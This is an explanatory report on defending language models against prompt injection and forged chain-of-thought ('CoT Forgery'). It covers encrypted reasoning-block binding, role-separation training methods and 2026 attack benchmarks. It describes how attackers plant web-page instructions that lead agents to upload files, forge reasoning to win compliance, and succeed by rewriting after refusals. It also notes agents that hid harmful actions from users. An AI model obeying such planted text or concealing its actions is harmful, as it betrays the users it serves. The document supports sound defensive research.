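Forking doesn't cause this problem. If Maya returns to the end of the second turn and asks about a buffet instead, the new branch inherits blocks 1 and 2. However, both versions of block 3 follow block 2. If the branches share a session identifier, the two versions have the same link, and the check wouldn't detect a swap. Giving each branch its own identifier after the fork would prevent this.

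### What the chain lets through

Panfilov and colleagues say the chain binds the user's turns as well as the reasoning, but the formula includes only the reasoning. Someone could therefore rewrite Maya's question before block 2 without breaking any link. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic describes editing earlier turns as a common technique for getting Claude to print its reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could also replay a whole conversation in order and get a compatible model to copy out the reasoning. They argue that the chain still makes the attack much harder, because the attacker needs the full session instead of a single block. That helps against someone who has obtained one block from a long session, but very little against a distiller who asks a strong model a single question, because the full session is then one block long. The distiller could send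 the next message to a weaker model that keeps earlier reasoning, and every link would match. The chain deliberately allows this so that customers can switch models.

### Order, integrity and compression

The proposal lists four properties that a practical scheme could have:

- **Order.** If block Y depends on block X, the provider can verify that X came first.
- **Full integrity.** Each block directly follows the one that originally came before it, with nothing removed in between.
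- **Leak monitoring.** The provider compares published or reported text with decoded reasoning and flags the account behind a match.
- **No reuse.** The provider never accepts the same block twice, in the same session or another one.

The rule against reuse is hard to reconcile with how these APIs work. Maya's software sends block 1 with her second message and again with her third, because the provider doesn't store the conversation. A provider that enforced the rule literally would reject the third message. To avoid this, it would have to issue fresh copies of old blocks at every turn or relax the rule. Enforcing the rule would also require a record of which blocks customers had already used, which would reduce the benefit of not storing conversations.

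Full integrity conflicts with compression, because compression removes blocks that the check needs. Panfilov and colleagues say that removing a block from the middle of the chain would force the provider to recompute every later hash. That would be true of an ordinary hash chain, where each link also covers the link before it, but with their formula as written above, only the next link would break. In either case, the provider would have to reissue genuine blocks whenever a customer shortened a conversation.

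Their solution is to guarantee order everywhere and full integrity only for unbroken runs of surviving blocks. They propose doing this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many items into a single hash called the root. If Maya's session grows to four blocks, the provider hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, and then computes

h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)

h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

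Suppose Maya's software now compresses the first two turns and discards their blocks. The provider keeps h12 and the root. When blocks 3 and 4 come back, the provider hashes them, combines the result with h12 and compares the combined hash with the root. A match shows that nobody has altered the two blocks, swapped them or removed anything between them.

The tree doesn't cover the summary that replaced the first two turns. If Maya's software wrote the summary, the provider can't tell whether it is accurate or whether someone has added an instruction to it. The provider also has to store some hashes for each compressed session, although these take much less space than the reasoning and don't reveal it.

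### What Anthropic built

Anthropic has announced rules that amount to context binding, but its documentation describes neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree. Anthropic's prefix check covers everything before a block, including the visible messages, which is close to the strict approach Panfilov and colleagues wanted to avoid. The differences show up if Maya has the same conversation with Claude Fable 5.2.

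| Case | Proposed hash chain | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tom sends block 2 from his account | Rejects it | Drop it without an error, unless the accounts are linked |
| Maya sends block 2 in another session | Rejects it | Return an error, or drop the block if she chose that setting |
| Maya's software compresses turn 1 but keeps block 2 | Rejects it without a Merkle record | Return an error or drop the block |
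| Maya forks the conversation after turn 2 | Accepts block 2 | Accept block 2, because nothing before it has changed |
| Someone rewrites the question before block 2 | Accepts it, using the formula as written | Return an error or drop the block |

Forking therefore still works under the strict approach. Switching models partly works, because Anthropic drops any blocks the new model can't read. Those blocks work again if the customer switches back, provided the customer's software has kept them.

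Compression was more disruptive. Anthropic says that customers who need to change their software probably most often need to do so because they compress conversations themselves. It also offers compression on its own servers, which can summarise older turns and keep recent ones word for word. Its *Troubleshooting thinking* says that this server-side compression never triggers the error.

Several other harmless practices do trigger the error, such as inserting a reminder for one turn and then removing it, or rebuilding the list of tools. The error message usually identifies what changed. Customers can fix the problem by adding new instructions at the end of the conversation instead of editing earlier text.

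Anthropic also lets customers leave out reasoning from earlier turns when they aren't using tools, but they can't remove a block between two that they keep. This resembles the Merkle proposal, which guarantees full integrity only for an unbroken run of remaining blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues don't say which of the other providers now tie blocks to a session. OpenAI's organisation check was already in use six months before the proposal.

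### Other ways to control blocks

Panfilov and colleagues also discuss four measures that don't depend on a hash chain.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side storage | Customers copying or moving encrypted reasoning | Storage, a more complex API and a conflict with zero data retention |
| Isolation between models | A weak model revealing a strong model's reasoning | Loss of reasoning when a customer changes models |
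| Revocation | Further use of a block after the provider detects abuse | Monitoring, and a record of revoked blocks |
| Key rotation | Any use of blocks made with the old key | Loss of reasoning in old conversations |

With server-side storage, the provider keeps the reasoning and gives the customer a random identifier for it. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) compares the choice between server-side storage and encrypted reasoning blocks to one web developers face. A site can store a visitor's session in its own database and give the browser a session number, or it can encrypt the whole session and have the browser store it. Encrypted reasoning blocks follow the second approach.

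OpenAI also offers to store responses. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a post on its developer forum, a user complains that the API won't supply encrypted reasoning for stored responses. The user could no longer move a conversation between projects or continue it after 30 days. Those restrictions make stolen reasoning harder to reuse, but they also tie the customer to OpenAI's database. Storage doesn't stop someone from asking a model to repeat its reasoning within the original conversation.

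Isolation blocks that route when the attacker relies on a weaker model. The strictest version accepts a block only from the model that produced it. A user in *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -> non-reasoning models* reports an OpenAI error message with exactly this rule, and the behaviour of GPT-5 and o4-mini in the July tests is consistent with it. Even under Anthropic's looser version, when a model refuses a request and another takes over, the replacement has to answer without the first model's reasoning.

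Revocation targets particular blocks, so most customers would never notice it. But the provider first has to detect the abuse, and can't recover anything the attacker has already read. On Anthropic's newer models, the API can similarly leave out a block made by another account that is no longer in good standing. This could disable a planted block after Anthropic bans the attacker, even if the block came from an older model that the account restriction doesn't cover. It wouldn't protect anyone who used the block before the ban.

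Key rotation is the only one of the four that deals with blocks people have already published. The new bindings cannot be added to those blocks, so the provider has to replace the key and refuse any block made with the old one. This would make the reasoning in all the public sessions from the August study unreadable, but it would also affect companies with paused work. Panfilov and colleagues suggest accepting both old and new blocks for a limited period and letting customers exchange old blocks for new ones if they prove the sessions were theirs. Attackers could keep using the old blocks until that period ended.

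Anthropic hasn't banned its older models' blocks outright, but it may have changed the key without announcing it. If so, only blocks made before the change would fail.

Changing keys also reduces a risk that comes from using one key for all customers. Each block needs a nonce, the number that the provider must never use twice with the same key. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green reports finding what looked like 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks and calls them "probably a bit too short". If a provider chose them at random, the chance of at least one repeat among *b* blocks would be roughly

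*b*² / (2 × 2⁹⁶)

Among a trillion blocks, the chance that any two share a nonce is about 1 in 160,000. That is small, but in common encryption methods a repeated nonce can reveal information about both texts and help an attacker forge authentication codes. Panfilov and colleagues recommend unpredictable nonces and a server-side check for repeats.

### Hostile input and plain text

A block can pass every check and still contain reasoning that an attacker influenced. Suppose Maya's agent reads a hidden instruction on a caterer's web page, accepts it and repeats it in its reasoning. The block belongs to Maya's account, comes from the right session and is in the right place, so context binding correctly accepts it. The model may then act on the instruction again in later turns.

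The prefix check does help with cleanup, but only once someone has noticed the injected text. If Maya deletes that text, every later reasoning block fails the check, so the bad idea can't survive in those blocks. A looser scheme that let her edit the visible messages would leave the affected reasoning in place.

Context binding also doesn't affect CoT Forgery, because the attack uses no reasoning block for the provider to check. Even if the provider verifies every genuine block and puts its contents inside reasoning tags, the model still has to give those tags more weight than the style of the surrounding text.

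## Building role boundaries into the model

The provider's software can identify exactly which tokens came from a web page, because it put them into the model's input. The model can identify them only by the tags at either end of the page, which may be thousands of tokens apart. Researchers have tried to give the model a better signal by marking the untrusted text itself or by changing how the model represents each untrusted token. Others use training to make the model more likely to ignore planted commands.

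### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text throughout. In one version, software replaces every space in a web page with an unusual symbol, so even a command halfway down the page carries the mark. The system message tells the model to treat text containing the symbol only as information.

Spotlighting is easy to deploy because it needs no retraining, but the model has to follow an instruction about the marks added to untrusted text, and it often doesn't. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) compared several defences on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of one set of fixed attacks from 99% to 84%, and that of another set, which hid commands in reference passages, from 97.5% to 48%.

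StruQ puts untrusted data in its own section of the input, as Chen, Peng and colleagues explain in *SecPO* (2026). StruQ marks the start and end of that section with reserved tokens and trains the model to obey only commands outside it. As with role tags, attackers can't write these tokens but can imitate them.

### The positional shortcut

Training a model on labelled sections doesn't guarantee that it learns to use the labels. In *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each one, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read as either input for that task or a new request. For instance, if the task was to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", the model had to classify the question instead of answering it.

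The researchers then tested the model with attacks that it hadn't seen in this training, so it couldn't pass by remembering them. It resisted many, but partly by using shortcuts, such as relying on the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user sections, the model's output hardly changed, which suggests it was following certain kinds of instruction wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped.

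The model's other shortcut was to give special authority to whatever came nearest the start of the input. When the researchers put a few bland sentences before the real instruction, such as a reminder that the model was an AI assistant, its accuracy on one attack test fell from 100% to below 50%. They got a similar failure by changing only the position numbers that the model attaches to tokens, which rules out the wording as the cause.

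More training examples can also fix this shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expect other shortcuts to replace it. They prefer to strengthen the real signal by leaving a gap in the position numbers between sections. If the system section ends at position 8, the user section starts at 9 + *d* instead of 9, where *d* is the size of the gap. The gap keeps the words in order within each section and makes the boundary much easier to detect. It substantially improved role separation.

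Ye and colleagues used role probes and found a related weakness in a model without this special training. They report that tokens registered less as system text the further they were from the start, and that inserting extra system tags made no difference.

### Changing the embedding

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "upload" normally has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's web page. Instructional segment embeddings (ISE) change this by adding to each token's embedding a learned list of numbers that represents the token's role.

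Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embedding instead. If E(x) is the usual embedding of token x, the model receives

e(x) = E(x), if x is part of an instruction

e(x) = R E(x), if x is part of the data

R divides the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Rotation preserves the relationships between embeddings, so "upload" and "download" remain as different as before, but every token in the data now has a different embedding from the same token in an instruction. The software applies the rotation after the attacker has written the text, so the attacker can't undo it by changing the wording.

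The model then needs further training to use the rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues trained on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, with no attacks among them. They measured separation by checking whether models carried out an extra command when it appeared in the instructions but ignored it when it appeared in the data. ASIDE improved this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models with ordinary delimiters. Averaged across six models, the success rate of hidden-command attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45% to 36% on another. ISE barely improved on delimiters.

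Part of the reason may be that ASIDE's signal lasts through more of the model's layers. With either method, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instructions from data at the first layer. In later layers, ISE's advantage mostly disappeared, while ASIDE kept the two more distinct. The signal also affected behaviour, since ASIDE models obeyed planted commands almost twice as often when the researchers gave those commands the embeddings of instructions.

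These tests used fixed attacks and single exchanges, and ASIDE has performed badly with agents. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to gpt-oss-20b and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of office and banking tasks. With no attack present, the adapted model completed 9 of 95 tasks, compared with 60 for the original model. Usually it never called a tool. In one case it wrote that it was fetching the user's to-do list and then stopped. The team included three of ASIDE's creators and tried several versions, so careless adaptation is an unlikely explanation.

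### Preference training

SecAlign trains the model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. Each training example takes four steps:

1. Take an ordinary request that comes with some data, such as writing a program to find the prime numbers in a given range.
2. Plant an unrelated command in the data, such as finding an anagram of "fire".
3. Collect two answers from the original model, a good one that does what the user asked and a bad one that obeys the planted command.
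4. Adjust the model to make the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

The training increases this quantity:

log [p(good | attacked) / p₀(good | attacked)] − log [p(bad | attacked) / p₀(bad | attacked)]

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gives the same answer, and "attacked" means the input with the planted command. Comparing with the original model stops the model being trained from drifting too far and losing its abilities.

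Chen and colleagues point out that the original model follows the attacker's command on attacked inputs, so the comparison keeps the new model close to the behaviour that training should remove. Their method, SecPO, calculates p₀ from the clean input, which keeps the new model close to the original's behaviour when there is no attack. This has the most effect on examples where the planted command changed the original model's preference the most.

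They also trained against stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker model proposed eight versions of the planted command, a judge scored the results, and the attacker tried again, for 240 attempts in all. The model then trained on the best attempt. On Qwen3.6-27B, reusing these attacks cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new formula cut it to 13.3%. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

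SecAlign seems to teach a shortcut much like the positional one. Shilov and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter version, Meta-SecAlign, about Thai food, then asked how to make a dish, which the data section gave as chocolate chip cookies. It wrote a recipe for pad thai. When they asked why it's a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, it went back to the recipe. With one worked example before each school maths problem, its accuracy was 2%, compared with 93.7% for the original model, because it often answered the example instead of the problem. The training data contained only single exchanges, so the model could do well by following the first instruction it found.

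### Signals inside the network

Several 2026 methods add a role signal in the model's later layers without changing its weights. Penman's semantic overlays are small trained networks that adjust the model's activations for each untrusted token, at every layer except the first. On Qwen3.5-9B, an overlay meaning "do not execute instructions in this span" reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 12.8% to zero, and the model could still quote the marked text exactly. A much simpler version, which added one learned vector at each layer, did nearly as well on most tests, so the important part is evidently putting a trained signal on the right tokens.

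*Heads of Security* adjusts attention, the process by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a score *s*. The method multiplies the resulting weight by a learned gate *g* between 0 and 1:

weight of token *j* ∝ *g* × exp(*s*ⱼ)

If an attention head would have divided its attention equally between a user's request and a planted command, a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text shifts the split to 91% for the request and 9% for the command. Each head learns its own gates, so heads that carry out instructions can give a web page very little attention while others still attend to it. The gates add only 18,432 parameters to gpt-oss-20b and are trained on SecAlign's data.

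These results show how the methods fared against attacks that researchers revised or trained until they worked:

| Defence | Model | Adaptive attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | gpt-oss-20b | Trained attacker model | 97% | 85% |
| Heads of Security | gpt-oss-20b | Trained attacker model | 97% | 10% |
| SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B | Up to 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% |
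| SecPO | Qwen3.6-27B | Up to 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 8.8% |
| Semantic overlay | Qwen3.5-9B | Attacker model rewrites the command | 97% | 10.8% |

SecAlign did little to stop these attacks, although it had done very well against fixed ones. The newer methods resisted them far better, though the 10% figure for *Heads of Security* is for medium reasoning effort. At low effort, an attacker trained against the defence succeeded 36% of the time. The gates also reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's task completion rate on one agent test from 33.7% to 18.3%.

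An attacker who has the model's weights does better still. Such an attack beat the overlay on 72% of test items, which fell to 14% after Penman trained the overlay against it. A comparable attacker eventually reached a 50% success rate against the defence in *Heads of Security*, but needed about three times as much computing power.

### Whether the boundaries would stop forged reasoning

All these experiments used planted commands rather than forged reasoning, and Chen and colleagues switched reasoning off in their main experiments. They did try their training attacks with SecOPD, a method for reasoning models that three of them had helped develop. This reduced attack success on a large agent test from 48.4% to 15.5%, but those attacks weren't forgeries either.

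Shilov and colleagues followed Ye and colleagues' suggestion to test a defence with role probes. Without the gates, gpt-oss-20b mostly failed to represent tool outputs as tool text. With them, the probes identified tool text much more accurately, and planted commands scored lower on Userness. Some of the gain in accuracy may be automatic, because the gates treat tool text differently and a probe can detect the difference. The lower Userness is stronger evidence, because it means the commands resembled the user's text less. The team examined only the user and tool roles, so the experiment did not measure CoTness.

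These methods may help against forged reasoning on a web page, because the agent version of CoT Forgery still needs a command, such as one to upload a file. A model that ignores every command on the page won't carry it out, however persuasive the forgery is. But the training teaches models to ignore commands while still using the page's information. A forged passage can present its conclusion as information, and nobody has tested how a defended model would treat it.

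The chat version is harder to stop. *Heads of Security* puts the system message, the user's message and the model's own reasoning in a single trusted category, so its gates can't distinguish a forgery in the user's message from real reasoning. Marking the user's message as data wouldn't solve this, because a chatbot has to follow the user's instructions. The model would need a separate signal for text that it should obey but didn't write. Such a signal looks feasible, since Zverev and colleagues mention that ASIDE could add rotations for more roles, and overlays can carry many meanings.

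### Detecting a mismatch

A provider could also leave the boundary as it is and look for passages that the model misreads. Before the model answers, the provider would flag any text from the user or a tool that a role probe scores as reasoning. Ye and colleagues left this detection idea as an open question.

The provider would run the input through the model, record the activations, and flag any passage outside the reasoning tags whose average CoTness exceeded a chosen threshold. A forger would find this hard to evade, because the rewriting that lowered CoTness in the original experiments also made most forgeries fail. But Mogford found that the score didn't predict success among forgeries alone, so a patient attacker might find one that scores low and still works.

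A bigger problem is that attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 message in 100,000 is an attack, and that the detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. These figures are assumptions, not measurements. Ten million messages would then produce the following results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Honest messages (9,999,900) | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

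Only 90 of the 100,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 1,100. For at least half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 111,000 honest messages.

Even the accuracy assumed for the detector may be too high. The detector would score at least 0.89 on Gupta and Tembey's scale, where 1 is perfect, but their adapted role probe scored only about 0.8 on ordinary injections. But their probe tested for resemblance to system text, and a probe for reasoning might do better.

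The false alarms would also affect some users more than others, so a provider that blocked every flagged message would repeatedly block the same people. People have honest reasons to paste text that sounds like a model's reasoning. A programmer might paste an agent's log to find out why it deleted a folder, and a student might ask one model to check another's working. Software designers also often write about what "the user" wants, and that phrase is among the strongest markers of reasoning style.

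The provider could respond more gently by having another model rewrite the flagged passage in plain prose. This would stop most forgeries from working but would be useless to someone who wanted the exact wording checked. The provider could also run a second detector on flagged messages only. If that detector was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 1 in 13 of the remaining flags would be actual forgeries. Two detectors that both react to style would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

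### Limiting what an agent can do

Some designs accept that an attacker may fool the model, so they restrict what happens next. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Penman describes such systems as keeping untrusted data away from the model that acts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and supplies the amount and account number. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

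If the email contains forged reasoning in favour of uploading the user's files, the second model may accept all of it, but it can't add an upload to the program. It could still return the attacker's account number. Because the software has a record that the number came from an email, it can ask the user before paying.

Defences inside the model have trouble with this last kind of attack. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) subtracts a learned pattern from the activations of every token in a tool's output. An attacker who searched for effective wording got a planted command past this defence on 3 of 18 test samples. When the attack instead changed a detail in an action the user had requested, it succeeded on 5 of 18. Russinovich concludes that agents also need controls on where such details come from, which CaMeL provides.

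This design is less flexible because the first model has to plan without reading the data, which is awkward when the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list.

CaMeL offers little protection in chat, because the harm is in the reply itself. The harmful request and the forged reasoning also come from the user, whose instructions the system is supposed to follow.

### Adoption

It is hard to tell which of these methods AI developers use. Meta has publicly released the weights of Meta-SecAlign, a model that uses SecAlign. This is the clearest case of a large developer publishing a model with one of these defences. *CounterSteer* comes from someone who works at Microsoft Azure, but Microsoft's products don't necessarily include it.

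Chen and colleagues say that companies' large-scale methods of training against prompt injection remain proprietary. A commercial model could therefore have stronger role boundaries than any open one, but outsiders could judge this only by attacking it.

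## Attack tests on models released since

Security researchers and contest entrants have attacked newer models hundreds of thousands of times, but mostly with ordinary prompt injections. The success rates that Ye and colleagues published for CoT Forgery all come from models released in 2025. There is much less evidence about how later models handle forged reasoning than about how they handle injection in general.

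### Repeating the original attack

The original tests covered six models from OpenAI and three from Chinese developers, but none from Anthropic or Google, so they provide no baseline for Claude or Gemini. In June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that closed models were more resistant, but they gave no rate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or any other 2026 model. Mogford's rebuild retested gpt-oss-20b, one of the original targets, and added no newer model.

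A proper rerun would need forgeries that match the new model's reasoning style. The 2025 forgeries imitated how models reasoned in 2025. If a newer model reasons in a different style, its refusal of those forgeries is weak evidence of how it would treat an updated one.

Researchers would also need to measure how often each request succeeds alone, with forged reasoning, and with the same argument in plain prose. The difference between the success rates for forged reasoning and plain prose (61% and 10% in the original tests) is the effect of sounding like the model. Researchers would also need to test harmless but forbidden requests, such as asking the garden centre's chatbot for a cake recipe, because a model that refuses every harmful request would show no difference whether or not it recognised roles.

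An agent that does well on ordinary injection tests can still be vulnerable to CoT Forgery. In the original agent experiment, agents given ordinary injections attempted the theft 0 to 2% of the time, except for gpt-oss-20b at 26%. With forged reasoning, the rates were 56 to 70%.

The replay tests by Panfilov and colleagues don't show whether newer models resist CoT Forgery either, because they placed text from one model in the real reasoning section of another. A model could fail those tests and still reject a forgery in a user's message.

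The remaining results in this section measure resistance to injection or jailbreaks as a whole. None measures defence against forged reasoning separately.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A model that resists 995 of the 1,000 known attacks in a benchmark scores 99.5%, but an attacker can try one that isn't in the benchmark, read the refusal and adjust. The developer may also have trained the model on the benchmark's attacks.

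In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), human attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The models they attacked, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, are now old, so the result doesn't show how often attacks would succeed against current models, but the problem the study exposed in fixed benchmarks remains.

AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found the same pattern in jailbreaks of frontier models. Fixed templates, such as ciphers or role-play stories that disguise a request, succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model, so a test that used only these templates would have made the models look almost immune to jailbreaks. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came from an attacker model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually needing only one or two rewrites.

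In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security". It has also stopped reporting one injection benchmark, which could no longer distinguish better models from worse ones because several generations of Claude had scored at or near the maximum.

How OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 is less clear. Ye and colleagues cite its tests as an example of developers' move to adaptive attacks. But according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the April system card has a single section on prompt injection, which tests known attacks against connectors, the links between a model and outside services. If VentureBeat is right, the GPT-5.5 score doesn't measure how well the model resists attacks adapted to it.

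"Adaptive" can also mean several things. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker called Shade refines its attacks against earlier models on a set of scenarios, and Anthropic then runs it against the new model on the same scenarios. Some of the new model's apparent improvement could come from the attacks having been tuned to other models. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, Anthropic says the attacker was optimised directly against the test cases.

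### How the models of 2026 compared

The Opus 5 card has the broadest comparison between developers. It uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several AI developers. In a contest, entrants looked for hidden instructions that would make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The benchmark contains 1,130 of their attacks across 28 scenarios, chosen because the attacks tended to work on more than one model.

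Anthropic estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts, with reasoning switched on.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

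Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards but tested the other models through their public services, which may have had some, so any bias from this difference would favour the other models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't in the table because entrants wrote these injections while attacking it and other models, so its score isn't comparable.

OpenAI's own tests ranked its models differently. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI attacked them with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses. In results from August, instructions hidden in material that an agent processes succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Luna did slightly better than Sol on this test, but was more than twice as easy to attack on Gray Swan's.

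GPT-Red was much less successful with direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. These worked on Sol about 0.05% of the time. Direct attacks are the closest category to the chat version of CoT Forgery, because both arrive in the user's message. But the category covers any method of overriding instructions, so the 0.05% figure isn't the success rate of forged reasoning alone.

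Results also vary with the agent's task. The next table gives Anthropic's per-attempt success rates for two generations of Opus, again with reasoning on.

| Setting | Attempts | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
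| Web browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

Opus 5 is clearly better than Opus 4.8 at all three, but a newer or larger model isn't always safer. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding, slightly less often than on Opus 5, but 29.7% of the time in the browser. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had a rate of 5.9% in the browser test that VentureBeat describes, which also used 129 environments. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the lowest browser rate in the July results, at 0.93%.

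Reasoning has no consistent effect either. Turning reasoning on reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

Both tables cover models from mid-2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2. These newer models may not have similar scores, since the figure rose from 5.9% to 29.7% between two Mythos models.

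### What the safeguards add

The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic calls them probes, but they aren't role probes. For the browser test, Anthropic used auto mode, which adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

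Auto mode cut Opus 4.8's failures from nearly a third of attempts to one in 1,290. VentureBeat gives a failure rate of 0.5% for the same model with the safeguards Anthropic reported in May. The lower figure in July came from a different set of safeguards around the same model, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 had become better at recognising where text came from.

These layers might stop the web-page version of CoT Forgery, because the forged reasoning comes with a command to do something dangerous. The first layer would miss the chat version because it checks only tool results, and the second may have no action to block.

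A model that resists every test attack in one product can still be vulnerable in another. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack gets the agent to run hostile code while apparently doing something routine, and doesn't rely on forged reasoning. Rehberger reports that it works 80% of the time. Anthropic had recorded no successes in 1,290 browser attempts against the same model with the same kind of protection.

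Since September, some of Anthropic's results have described more than one model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the fallback its customers get, in which Opus 4.8 may answer requests that a classifier blocks. This is sensible for judging the product, but it makes it harder to learn how well Fable 5.1 itself resists injection. The names also complicate matters. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

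### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects any other, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
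|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Making a model ten times harder to attack therefore means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That matters a lot if each attempt takes a skilled person an hour, and much less if a program can make thousands overnight.

Real attempts are seldom independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. (The match with the 63% in the worked example is a coincidence.)

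The formula overshoots because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Opus 5's computer-use result is an extreme case. Its 0.54% success rate comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded about once in 13 attempts in that scenario and never in 200 attempts at each of the others. If the risk had been the same everywhere, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

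VentureBeat gives a similar set of figures for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 78.6% and 57.1% rates correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use test. So the safeguards probably protected a few scenarios completely and left most of them open to an attacker who keeps trying.

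An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt. AI4I's attacker model succeeded this way after one or two rewrites. An attacker can also reuse a working attack on other people who have the same model, and those attempts will tend to succeed together. CoT Forgery is especially suited to reuse because one style of writing worked for a wide range of requests. The original experiments allowed only one attempt per request, so their success rates may understate what a persistent attacker could have achieved.

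Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker, who gets many attempts at a known scenario. On a live service, the attacker often doesn't know how the company has set up its agent, and repeated failures make detection more likely.

Different ways of counting explain much of the gap between two benchmarks' attack success rates for Opus 4.5. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports that 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of 13 models, compared with 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. These rates come from a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts. They include entrants' failed drafts, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent both did the harmful thing and concealed it from the user. The other benchmark's 4.7% for Opus 4.5 is the rate for attacks already known to be strong.

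Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 paper in which a set of automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4. They take this as evidence that models had improved only somewhat since late 2025, and they expect people who adapt their attacks to succeed more often. The 11% rate can be compared with the other rates for Opus 4.5 only if the attempts and settings match.

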